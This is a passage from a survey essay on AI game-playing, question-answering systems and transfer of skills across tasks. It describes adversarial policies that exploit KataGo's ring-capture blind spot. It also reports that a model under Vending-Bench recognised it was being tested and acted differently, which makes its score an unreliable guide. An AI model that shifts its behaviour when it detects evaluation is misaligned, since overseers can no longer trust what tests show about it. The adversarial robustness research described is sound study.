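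Libratus, which Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built at Carnegie Mellon University, used this method for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Before the match it computed a strategy for a simplified version of the game that treated similar hands and bet sizes as the same. During play it computed a more detailed strategy for the rest of each hand. Overnight it filled in gaps in its strategy that its opponents had been probing with unusual bets. In January 2017 it beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands by an average of 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is one of the two compulsory bets that start each hand).

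A Nash equilibrium strategy no longer protects a player when there are more than two players, because two opponents can together hurt a third who is using one. Brown and Sandholm's next program, Pluribus, therefore had no theoretical guarantee. It learned a basic strategy through self-play and searched a few moves ahead during the game, allowing for possible changes in its opponents' style of play. In 2019 it won about 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands over 10,000 hands against five professionals. So the lack of a guarantee did not matter much in practice, at least in poker games where the players were not allowed to work together.

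### Real time and negotiation

StarCraft II is a video game in which players build economies and armies in real time and see only part of the map. DeepMind's AlphaStar first learned by imitating recorded human games. In a game like this, a system that learns only by playing itself can keep cycling through the same strategies, since one may beat a second, which beats a third, which beats the first. DeepMind therefore trained AlphaStar in a "league", which *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes as a structured pool of main agents and exploiters. The exploiters looked for weaknesses in the other agents, which then trained against the exploiters. In 2019 AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of the game's officially ranked players, though a few of the best humans may still have been better.

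Diplomacy is harder in another way, because players rarely win without allies and nobody has to keep a promise. Seven players control the great powers of Europe before the First World War, negotiate in private and then reveal their moves all at once. Cicero, which Meta introduced in 2022, combined a planning system with a language model. The planner used the board and the conversation so far to predict what each player would do, then chose moves that did well against those predictions without straying too far from how people play. The language model wrote messages to fit the plan, and filters removed messages that made no sense or contradicted the plan. In 40 anonymous online games, Cicero finished in the top 10% of those who had played more than once. It was strong but not superhuman, and it had learned from a large archive of human games and conversations.

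Diplodocus, Meta's program for the version of Diplomacy without conversation, surprised experienced players more. It often played Germany, traditionally a land power, mainly as a naval power. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), an expert credits Diplodocus with raising the standard of human play, but still avoids its full German opening because that opening commits the player so heavily to one alliance.

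General language models can now play the full game of Diplomacy without special training, though so far mostly against each other. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) tested each model in 20 games as France against the same set of opponents. Larger models tended to score higher, but error rates ranged from 6% to 14%. OpenAI's o3 clearly outscored Kimi-K2, a Chinese model, by 3.1 points when players could not talk, but its lead shrank to a statistically insignificant 0.65 points when they could negotiate. Skill at moving pieces may therefore matter less when players can negotiate, although two models and a small number of games are weak evidence for that.

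### Cheaper wins with more hidden information

The poker programs worked partly because Texas hold'em has so little hidden information. A player can hold only 1,326 different hands. In Stratego, a board game a little like chess, each side secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10³³ possible ways, far too many to consider one by one. DeepMind's DeepNash reached the top three on the Gravon online platform in 2022. Gravon's owner says in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that many players had thought no program would ever make the top ten. But the best humans remained ahead, despite industrial research that cost millions of dollars.

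That changed in 2025, when a program called Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time Stratego world champion, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1 (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025, *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*). It cost only a few thousand dollars to train. One of its networks learned to choose moves and predict results by playing against itself. It made large changes to its strategy early in training and small ones later, which made it less likely to cycle through the same strategies. Another network learned to guess the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, the program sampled several likely arrangements of those pieces, tried its options against each one and shifted towards the moves that did best. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses, and the program did not adapt to him.

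Straka and colleagues reported a similar result in 2026 for Generals.io, a simple real-time war game in which each player sees only the squares near their own territory. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, their program beat the two strongest human players, 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. It was trained by plain self-play, with no human games and no league. It is now hard to argue that hidden information alone keeps machines from winning. Sokota and colleagues mention financial markets, military conflict and negotiation as real-world cases of hidden information, but they say their approach is practical only for problems with "fast, accurate simulators".

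### What the wins relied on

A simulator is one of five conditions behind almost all of these results. Three of the others are what make a game a bounded contest: fixed rules, a clear score and a closed set of moves. Because of them, nothing the program has learned goes out of date, and no opponent can do something that the designers never thought of. The simulator and the remaining condition let the program practise:

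- **A perfect simulator.** The program practises on software that behaves exactly like the real game. Straka and colleagues replayed 10,000 ranked games in theirs, and every square matched on every turn.
- **Unlimited resets.** AlphaGo Zero could lose millions of games at no cost beyond electricity and computer time.

Even with a clear score, a program struggles to learn if it almost never wins at first. The Generals.io program could not initially learn on full-sized maps, because a player moving at random rarely finds the enemy base. Straka and colleagues started it with bases two to six steps apart and moved them further apart as it improved. Nobody can arrange a similar series of gradually harder coups or currency crises for an AI to practise on, except in a simulation that may be inaccurate.

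Cicero came closest to doing without some of these conditions. Its moves were limited, but it could write anything in its messages, and no simulator could predict exactly how a human would react. It made up for this with human data and became very good but not unbeatable. AlphaStar also started from human games, although the conditions for StarCraft were otherwise much like those for Go. These two programs fit the idea that superhuman play is easiest where a program can practise alone, and harder where it needs people to practise with. But two programs are too few to establish a rule, and today's language models converse far better than Cicero did.

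### Beating a superhuman Go program

Even when all five conditions hold, a program can be much better than any human on average and still have a glaring weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for such a weakness in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learned in much the same way as AlphaZero. They trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. It practised against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of against itself, and during its search it could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It had no access to the network's inner workings, and in the games it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

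The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early and won on a quirk of the computer scoring rules, which would hardly have worried a human player. After the team blocked that trick, a second adversary found a more serious flaw. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the stones. The adversary won 97% of games when KataGo made 4,096 search steps per move, enough for it to play well beyond human strength. The adversary still won 72% at 10 million steps, which would take over an hour per move on good home hardware.

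The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it is a poor Go player that amateurs beat easily. People can also use the trick without a computer. One member of the team, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time on a public server. He also won after giving it nine free stones, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Others have since used the same trick against several other Go programs.

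KataGo's developer responded by starting a small fraction of its training games from ring positions. The original adversary stopped working, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won 47% of games against the improved program at 4,096 steps. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested defences more thoroughly. A new attacker won 56% of games against the May 2024 version of KataGo, which had trained on many more ring positions, even at 65,536 steps. The team also trained a copy of KataGo through nine rounds, improving the attacker and the defender in turn. The last attacker still won 42% of games at 65,536 steps. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defender, won 81% at 512 steps but only 4% at 4,096. The team also built a Go program on a different kind of neural network, and it lost 78%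 of its games to a ring attack.

The defences made attacks more expensive, and each could stop an attack it had already been exposed to. But none protected against new attacks, even though a human beginner can learn to spot the ring in all its variations. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only against itself may never reach the positions where it is weak. An exact Nash equilibrium would have no such weakness, but self-play in a game as large as Go does not come close to one.

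Wang and colleagues allow that Go programs may be unusually fragile, and suggest that leagues or the methods used in poker might hold up better. Niemeijer found no reliable trick against Ataraxos in 20 games, but that is a tiny fraction of the practice the KataGo adversary had.

The KataGo results suggest that anyone hoping to dominate the world with a superhuman strategist shouldn't rely on its average win rate. A rival with a weaker system could still win, given a copy of the stronger one to practise against and enough time to find a flaw. But it helped the attackers that KataGo did not learn from its losses between games. A system that did, or whose owner kept it secret, would be considerably harder to beat this way.

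## How machines came to answer questions

A chess program picks from a list of legal moves, but a question in ordinary English doesn't come with a list of possible answers. The first question-answering programs avoided this problem by each covering one narrow subject. Later ones searched large collections of text, and today's language models answer mostly from what they learned in training. They now do well on examinations in so many subjects that almost nobody could pass them all. It is harder to tell how useful that ability is in a hospital or a business. IBM's attempt to adapt its quiz-show-winning system for medicine was an early test.

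### Turning a question into a database search

BASEBALL, a program from 1961, answered questions about one season of American League games. It first turned each question into what Green, Wolf and colleagues call a specification list in *Baseball*. For "Where did the Red Sox play on July 7?" the list was Place = ?, Team = Red Sox, Month = July, Day = 7. The program then looked for a game that matched the known items and printed the missing one. Some questions took several passes. To find how many days in July had eight teams playing, it listed the teams that played each day, counted them, and then counted the days with eight.

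The first version could not handle "and", "not" or "most", or questions about winning streaks. Green and colleagues expected to fix most of this without much trouble, but they considered ambiguity largely unsolved. They knew of five meanings for "Did the Red Sox win most of their games in July?"

LUNAR did a similar job for geologists studying the Apollo moon rocks. A geologist could ask for the average concentration of aluminium in high-alkali rocks without knowing that the database listed aluminium as an oxide and identified the rock type by a code. Woods (1977), in *Semantics and Quantification in Natural Language Question Answering*, reports that LUNAR answered 78% of questions correctly at a demonstration in 1971. Another 12% failed because of clerical errors, such as mistakes in the program's dictionary, and 10% because of serious problems interpreting the question. The geologists asked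 111 questions, according to Vice, and the program had much more trouble with people who were not geologists. LUNAR could answer questions only about the contents of its database, which somebody had to compile first.

### How Watson answered a clue

*Jeopardy!* is an American television quiz with clues on almost any subject. The first of three contestants to press a buzzer gets to answer, and a wrong answer loses as much money as a right one earns, so contestants need to know when to stay silent. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) analysed nearly 2,000 past games and found that winners typically answered 40% to 50% of the clues and got 85% to 95% of those right. IBM's existing question-answering program, after four weeks of adaptation, got 13% of clues right. Even on the 5% of clues where it was most confident, it was right less than half the time.

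Its replacement, Watson, could rarely work like BASEBALL, because it could look up the answer directly in a database for fewer than 2% of clues. Instead, it searched a stored collection of encyclopedias, news articles and other texts, with no connection to the web. Ferrucci and colleagues give the example of the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974". Watson dealt with a clue like this in six stages:

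1. It analysed the wording to work out what kind of answer the clue needed, in this case a man who had received a pardon.
2. It ran several searches and extracted several hundred candidate answers, including Nixon. For about 85% of clues, the right answer was somewhere in the top 250. If the right answer wasn't on the list at all, Watson had no chance.
3. Quick tests cut the list to about 100 candidates.
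4. It searched again for each remaining candidate together with the words of the clue. One passage it found was "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974."
5. More than 50 scoring programs assessed the evidence. Those that matched words gave Ford and Nixon nearly the same score, since the passage contains both names. A program that compared grammatical structure preferred Nixon, because the clue asks who received the pardon and Ford granted it.
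6. Watson merged different names for the same answer. A model trained on old clues then combined the scores into a single estimate of how likely the top answer was to be right, and Watson used this estimate and the state of the game to decide whether to press the buzzer.

This took two hours per clue on a single processor. IBM spread the work over 2,500 processor cores and cut the time to between three and five seconds.

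In January 2011, IBM's Watson, built by a team led by Ferrucci (2013), beat two human champions, Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, at the quiz show Jeopardy!. Watson finished with $77,147, Jennings with $24,000 and Rutter with $21,600. Its best-known mistake came in a final round, where contestants must answer even if they are unsure. Watson answered Toronto in the category "U.S. Cities", but it had bet only $947.

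IBM had already tried Watson's method on questions from TREC, a research competition, which were plainer factual questions than those on *Jeopardy!*. In 2008 the system got more than half of *Jeopardy!* clues right but only about 35% of the TREC questions. Its accuracy on TREC rose above 60% after the team added components built for that test and retrained the final scoring on TREC questions. The method therefore carried over well, but only after people had adapted it using questions with known answers.

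### Watson in medicine

In October 2013 IBM and the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston announced that Watson would help the hospital in its mission to end cancer, starting with leukaemia. Watson was supposed to read patients' records alongside the medical literature and suggest treatments. MD Anderson spent about $62 million on the project and put it on hold in 2016, before the system was in routine clinical use.

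Auditors from the University of Texas System, which includes MD Anderson, found that managers had bypassed normal purchasing rules. The hospital had also switched to new electronic records software, and nobody had updated Watson to work with it. The auditors explicitly declined to judge the science. Their findings are good evidence of poor management and a poor fit with the hospital's workflow, but almost no evidence of whether Watson's advice was any good.

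Watson for Oncology's advice is better documented. IBM developed the system with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and sold it to hospitals in several countries. A doctor entered a patient's details, and the system ranked possible treatments. Sloan Kettering's doctors trained it largely on invented patients, so it learned those doctors' preferences rather than how real patients had fared. In 2018 the health news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations. In one case the system suggested giving a severely bleeding patient a drug that can cause serious bleeding. Sloan Kettering said it believed the case came from testing rather than a real patient's treatment.

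Another difficulty was the lack of a clear score. A *Jeopardy!* clue has an agreed answer, but a cancer patient receives one course of treatment, and nobody learns how another would have worked. Many studies therefore measured how often Watson agreed with local doctors. At a hospital in Bangalore, the two agreed in 93% of breast cancer cases. But a system that always agreed with the doctors would be useless to them, and a disagreement doesn't show who was right.

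In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell the data and analytics business of Watson Health, its medical division, to the investment firm Francisco Partners, reportedly for a little over $1 billion. IBM had spent about $4 billion buying companies for the division. The case is weak evidence about current AI, because a general model has far more medical knowledge than Watson had and needs much less adaptation. But hospitals still have incomplete records and staff with established routines, and doctors still can't observe how a patient would have responded to a different treatment.

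### Answers from a general model

Large language models learn by predicting the next word in a huge amount of text, and they store a great deal of factual knowledge in their adjustable values as a result. To answer a question, a model produces a likely continuation, one word or part of a word at a time. Unlike Watson, it needs no database or separate list of candidate answers, but it can produce a false answer as fluently as a true one.

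Developers have since added ways to make the answers more reliable. With retrieval, the system searches for relevant documents and adds them to the model's input, which brings back part of Watson's approach. Tools let the model run a calculation instead of guessing the result. Developers also use reinforcement learning to train models to work through a problem step by step before answering.

One measure of this progress is GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. On the larger set it comes from, experts scored about 65% in their own fields, while skilled people from other fields scored about 34% even with access to the web. Leading models passed 90% on the Diamond questions by the end of 2025, so the test now barely distinguishes between them. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025) had already concluded that a good GPQA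 score was no longer a strong sign of progress.

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, tried to make a test that would last longer. It has 2,500 questions from dozens of subjects, each with a definite answer that is hard to find online. They discarded questions that leading models could already answer, so the first scores were bound to be low. The best model at launch, OpenAI's o1, got 8.3%. By February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 48.4%, compared with around 90% for human experts in their own fields, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026). By August, Claude Fable 5 led the independent tests reported in Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam*, with 55.5%. Testing methods vary, so small differences between these scores mean little, but the overall rise is far too large to be explained by differences in method. No human expert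 could score 90% across all the subjects, so the best models may well beat any single person overall while still losing to a specialist in each field.

### What an examination leaves out

Scale AI, which helped create Humanity's Last Exam, cautions that a high score alone would not suggest that a model could do research on its own. The examiners have already decided which questions are worth asking, and choosing a good question is often a large part of a researcher's work. Current models seem weak at this. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi quotes Anthropic's report on an exercise in which teams of experts worked with Claude Mythos 5.2, the version of Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards. The model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but it often overestimated how new an idea was and misjudged which technical details mattered.

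An exam question also contains everything needed to answer it except general knowledge. A company trying to buy a rival needs to know the lowest price the owners would accept, which the owners have good reason to keep secret. Knowing more about finance would help the company guess that price, but talking to someone who knows the owners might help more.

A wrong answer on Humanity's Last Exam scores the same as no answer, so a model loses nothing by guessing. Watson lost money when it answered wrongly on *Jeopardy!*, so IBM put a lot of work into estimating its confidence. Scale AI found that the models it tested in 2025 were systematically overconfident.

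Occasional errors become more serious when a system has to act, because one action may depend on many correct answers in a row. If a system is right 97% of the time at each step and can't correct its mistakes, it has about a 54% chance of completing 20 steps without an error. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured reliability on 544 questions that most people would find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently, over repeated tries and closely related versions of a question. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers involved misreading an image, so the weakness may matter less for work done entirely in text.

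One obvious reply is that the 54% figure is too pessimistic for many tasks, because models no longer only answer questions. An agent can search for missing information, carry out a plan and correct its own mistakes. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) credits the company's new models with designing three working electronic devices from scratch. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* relays another of the company's examples, in which an engineer asked Fable 5.2 for a prototype operating system. The model coordinated more than 1,000 copies of itself and other helpers for eight days, and the result runs on a laptop. Anthropic chose these successes itself, but they involve much more than answering quiz questions. Tests are changing too, and the main index in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*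 now combines a selection from Humanity's Last Exam with tests of office work and of scientific work done on a computer.

Agents' scores on such tests vary widely. On a test of business workflows, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9% and Fable 5.2 scored 51.4%, according to Hindustan Times. On a test of operating a computer, Fable 5.2 scored 89% with partial credit but 55% under strict marking, according to figures thezvi collects. Fable 5.2 also scored 64% on a set of physicians' tasks, slightly below an earlier Claude model, and only 7.2% on a test of legal work. The gap between answering and acting has therefore narrowed a good deal in software and much less in law, although a low score can also reflect strict marking. How long a task agents can complete and how well models forecast events are also relevant to this gap, but they raise separate problems.

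Vending-Bench comes closer to testing whether a model can handle the consequences of its decisions. The model runs a simulated business for a year, and its final bank balance is its score. Fable 5.2 did poorly, according to results thezvi quotes from Andon Labs, which developed the test. It placed small orders without bulk discounts, negotiated badly and paid 40% more for its stock, and had trouble with memory. But it had also recognised that it was being tested, and it suspected that failing suppliers and complaining customers were traps. Its caution may therefore have been a response to the test, and the result is a poor guide to how it would handle a real company's money.

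## Whether skill at one task carries over to others

AlphaZero mastered chess, shogi and Go. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI language model, has solved open problems in mathematics and finished the video game *Pokémon FireRed*. People call both of these transfer, meaning that success at one task brings success at another, but the word covers three different things:

- **Direct transfer.** A trained system does a task unlike anything in its training, without being retrained.
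- **Method transfer.** Developers reuse a training method to build a separate system for the new task.
- **Coverage.** One model can do both tasks because its training included both, or material much like them.

AlphaZero shows only method transfer, not direct transfer or coverage, because DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. Chollet (2019) wrote in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that he knew of no use of the method outside board games, but DeepMind later turned the problem of finding faster ways to multiply matrices into a game and adapted AlphaZero to play it.

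A general model has very broad coverage, since its training text deals with law, medicine, chess and nearly everything else people write about. Method transfer works too, because developers can apply the same reinforcement learning to coding, mathematics or any other task with a checkable answer. Direct transfer is harder to demonstrate, because outsiders rarely know what a model was trained on. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a game released after the model's training data ended. But the game is a sequel, and the training data may have included a good deal about the original.

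Arguments about AI often switch between these meanings. AlphaZero mastered chess within hours, but its success was method transfer and depended on having a perfect copy of each game to practise on. Nobody has a perfect copy of the currency market, so the claim that an AI good at games could master currency trading just as fast depends on direct transfer, which AlphaZero never showed. It is a similar mistake to infer from a model's examination results in many subjects (coverage) that it could handle a crisis unlike any on record (direct transfer). Sceptics sometimes make the opposite mistake by treating a chess program's inability to play Go as evidence about what a model trained on both could do.

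### The case against reading much into games

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus accused AI researchers of a "first-step fallacy", a name he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. The fallacy is to assume that AI research has been on a single path towards human-like intelligence since it began, so that every improvement counts as progress. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

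Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, finds the same assumption in how people greeted Deep Blue, Watson and GPT-3, an early large language model. All three were described as steps towards something much bigger. She adds that people are bad at judging which tasks are hard for machines. People find walking down a crowded pavement easier than chess because they don't notice how much perception and common sense walking takes. For machines, chess has often been easier. A win at chess is therefore weaker evidence of a machine's other abilities than it would be of a person's.

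Chollet, then a researcher at Google, made the most detailed version of the case. It goes roughly as follows:

1. A person who plays chess well must be good at learning in general, because nobody is born knowing chess.
2. A machine can get the same skill in other ways. Its builders can put in their own knowledge, as with Deep Blue, or give it almost unlimited practice, as with AlphaZero.
3. So a machine's skill at a task is not evidence of general ability, unless we know how much knowledge and practice went into it.
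4. Skill that comes from built-in knowledge or massive practice tends to fail when a situation differs much from what the builders or the training data provided for.
5. Important tasks in the real world keep producing such situations.

Chollet illustrates the second step with a program that hardly learns at all. It stores a good move for each of a huge number of positions in a video game, and in a new position it copies the move stored for the most similar one. With enough stored positions, it could beat any human at the game, but it would be useless at anything else. Chollet therefore proposes to measure intelligence by how efficiently a system uses what it already knows and new experience to gain new skills across a range of tasks. By this measure, a program that reaches a certain level in an afternoon is more intelligent than one that needs a thousand years of play to reach it, even though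 they play equally well.

His example for the fourth step is OpenAI Five, which played the team video game *Dota 2*. It trained on 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top human players, but it could play only a restricted version with 16 characters instead of more than 100. OpenAI then let the public play against it, and within days people who were not champions had found reliable ways to beat it.

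The first three steps still look right. The last two describe how particular systems behave, and later systems might differ, as Chollet allowed. He wanted later systems tested on tasks new to both them and their developers. Similarly, Dreyfus's argument shows that success at chess doesn't prove progress towards general intelligence, but it can't show where machines will get stuck. Dreyfus could sound rash when he did name an obstacle. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, mocked him for doubting that a computer-controlled arm could move fast enough to play ping-pong.

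### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks we can learn a good deal more than this from games. He and the economist Robin Hanson had argued for years about whether one AI project could suddenly pull far ahead of everyone else, a scenario they called "foom". Hanson thought accumulated knowledge and specialised components from many companies would matter too much for that to happen.

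Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo Zero was evidence against Hanson's view. In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), he argues that DeepMind discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and got a stronger player. The program was also simpler than its predecessor and did not rely on parts from a wide market of suppliers. Within about two years, Go programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to playing far beyond human ability. Yudkowsky accepts that Go is a closed system and that AlphaGo Zero is not a general AI, but he notes that people still needed centuries to learn the game. He challenges anyone who thinks the real world will slow AI down to say explicitly that they are assuming it contains vital facts machines can't absorb quickly, and that a great deal depends on whether this is true.

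Hanson replied that Go is a single narrow domain. Computer science already had many simple, general tools that outperform people at particular jobs, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and AlphaGo Zero was one more. Most useful software combines many simple tools in complicated ways, and managing the complications is usually the hard part. An economy contains a vast number of different tasks, so he expected it to improve through many small tools rather than one final invention. He thought better evidence would come from seeing how complex a system has to be before it is good at a wide range of things.

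Large language models have since provided some of that evidence. Kokotajlo commented on Yudkowsky's essay that much the same could be said of GPT-2 and GPT-3. They used a simple, standard design and a lot of computing power, and they beat many specialised algorithms without extra training for each task. These models are a bigger problem for Hanson's view than Go was, because they can perform many kinds of task.

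But it supports only half of Yudkowsky's point. AlphaGo Zero learned without human knowledge, while language models get most of their abilities from an enormous amount of human writing. They absorbed it quickly, as he would have expected. Knowledge that nobody has written down, such as which official in a ministry can get something done, may be much slower to acquire. Each new field also still takes separate work. Reasoning models can automate a field if they already know enough about it and their answers can be checked exactly, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), but collecting the knowledge and building the checkers is expensive. Hanson seems to have been wrong about how complicated a broad system must be, but at least partly right that putting one to work takes many small improvements.

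### A test with no instructions

Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which builds the kind of test he had asked for. The foundation's third series, ARC-AGI-3, consists of puzzle games that come with no explanation except that the model should win. The model sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. It can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and then sees what changes. It has to find out what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to get there, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The designers left out words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", and tried to make every game unlike existing games and the others in the set. They published 25 games and kept another 110 private, which have different and harder mechanics.

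The score depends on how many actions the model needs. If people typically finish a level in *h* actions and the model takes *a*, its score for the level is

(*h* / *a*)²

up to a cap. A model that takes twice as many actions as people therefore gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, out of a total of 15. A model that finishes the first three levels as efficiently as people, and fails the other two, scores 6/15, or 40%. If it takes twice as many actions on those three levels, it scores only 10%.

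The foundation describes the games as 100% solvable by humans because at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

When the test came out in March 2026, the best model scored half a percent. Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came close to a perfect score under one set of conditions. The main results are these:

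| Model | Date | Games | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | Private | Standard | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | Private | Standard | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | Public | Standard | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | Public | OpenAI's memory settings | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Private | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Private | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

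A harness is the software around a model that shows it the game, carries out its moves and determines what it can remember. OpenAI found that the official harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material, the score on the public games nearly tripled. OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores, but it uses these same settings in its own products.

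ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports Astra's scores in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra keeps only the notes it chooses to write. In the Provider Adapter harness, it also keeps its hidden reasoning and summarises long conversations. Memory mattered more than how long the model thinks. Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness with its reasoning effort set to "none", and 62.7% in the Standard harness with the effort at its maximum. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the two scores come from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, the rise is from 7.8% to 62.7%.

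The lower figure is better for comparing companies, but the higher one is better evidence of what an AI system could do in the world, where its owner would surely let it remember its own plans. Neither harness includes guidance on how to play the games. Some others do, and scores achieved with them are much weaker evidence of transfer. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games and then tried the harnesses on the rest. With one of them, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's harness raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 85.1%, but only on the public games, which anyone can study in advance.

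Astra's result is the best evidence so far for direct transfer. The games were private, and in the Provider Adapter, at its highest reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the typical successful human on 96% of levels, so it did not win by trying everything. ARC Prize also found that Astra reduced each game in its notes to a compact set of rules and coordinates, written in its own shorthand. In separate tests where it could run code, it wrote small programs for each game, such as a maze solver that it later extended to handle guards and moving patrols.

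One serious doubt is that part of Astra's score may come from training on similar games rather than from skill that carries over. Developers can generate millions of puzzles like those in a published test and train on them, and the foundation believes that something like this happened, on purpose or not, with its two earlier series. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, the model used the correct colour code for ARC puzzles although the prompt never mentioned it. The public ARC-AGI-3 games had been available for months by September 2026, and outsiders cannot check what Astra trained on. However, the private games differ enough from the public ones that such training probably doesn't explain the whole score.

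The games are also much simpler than the real world. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, every level has a definite goal, and a wrong move usually leads to little more than some extra actions. ARC Prize declines to call Astra a general intelligence because the test has fixed, closed-ended rules. The model is also still expensive. The near-perfect run cost about $340 per game, while human testers were paid about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

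### Training on games to get better at something else

A more direct test of whether games build general skills is to train a model on games and then test it on something else. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) did this with small language models and three games: tic-tac-toe, a tiny version of poker and a simple negotiation game. Each model learned by self-play and saw no mathematics problems during this training. *SPIRAL* then tested each model on eight sets of questions, six in mathematics and two covering other academic subjects.

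After training on three games, one model with 4 billion parameters improved its average score from 34.0% to 44.5%. Training on poker alone raised it to 43.4%, so the other two games added little. A copy trained to imitate 25,000 games from a stronger model reached only 39.7%. Liu and colleagues found habits in the models' written reasoning that are useful in both poker and mathematics, such as working through cases one by one and calculating the average payoff of a choice.

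The gains depended on the model and the training setup. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which its developer had already trained to follow instructions, improved by only 2 points. Training against a fixed opponent failed, because the model learned to exploit that opponent instead of reasoning better. When training didn't correct for the advantage of playing first or second, the models stopped writing out their reasoning after about 200 training steps, and the benefit disappeared.

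The experiment shows that practice at a game can improve performance on a task that looks quite different. The models may already have had much of the mathematical ability, with the games mainly teaching them to reason more carefully before answering. That would fit the small gain for the model with more previous training. But the skills moved from one set of tasks with clear scores to another. Nobody has yet shown that a model trained on poker becomes better at something like running a company.

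### Why scores rise together

Newer models usually do better than older ones on most tests at once. Epoch AI, the research institute that tried models on its own office work, uses this pattern to combine many tests into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In simplified form, the index assumes that a model's expected score on a test is

1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the test's difficulty, and *k* is how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. If *k* is 1, the expected score is 50% when *C* equals *D*, 73% when *C* is one unit higher, and 88% when it is two units higher. The procedure finds the values of *C*, *D*, and *k* that best fit all the known scores. Each model has only one *C* for all the tests, so the fit can be good only if models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others.

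A correlation between scores on different tasks does not show that skill at one carries over to the others. Chollet compares general intelligence with physical fitness. People who run fast also tend to swim well and do more sit-ups, so one could calculate a general fitness score. A high score would not mean that someone could survive on Venus, because all the tests are things human bodies can do. In AI, developers usually train each new model with more computing power and on more material from many fields at once, so its scores in chemistry and law could rise together even if learning chemistry did not make it better at law.

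The exceptions are also large enough to matter. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at long software tasks but scored almost nothing on puzzle games that many people finish in minutes, though the harness explains some of that gap. Fable 5.2 leads a general index but scores very low on legal work. A single index is a reasonable guide to which of two models is better overall, but it doesn't reliably predict whether the better one can do a particular job that nobody has tested.

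### Which kind of transfer the evidence supports

Coverage is no longer in serious dispute, since one model can write software, discuss cancer treatments and play video games. Method transfer is also well supported wherever a computer can check the result and practice is easy. The evidence for direct transfer is much newer. It is strong for small, closed puzzles where a model can experiment freely, but there is little evidence for tasks that involve rivals, incomplete information and results that take months to arrive.

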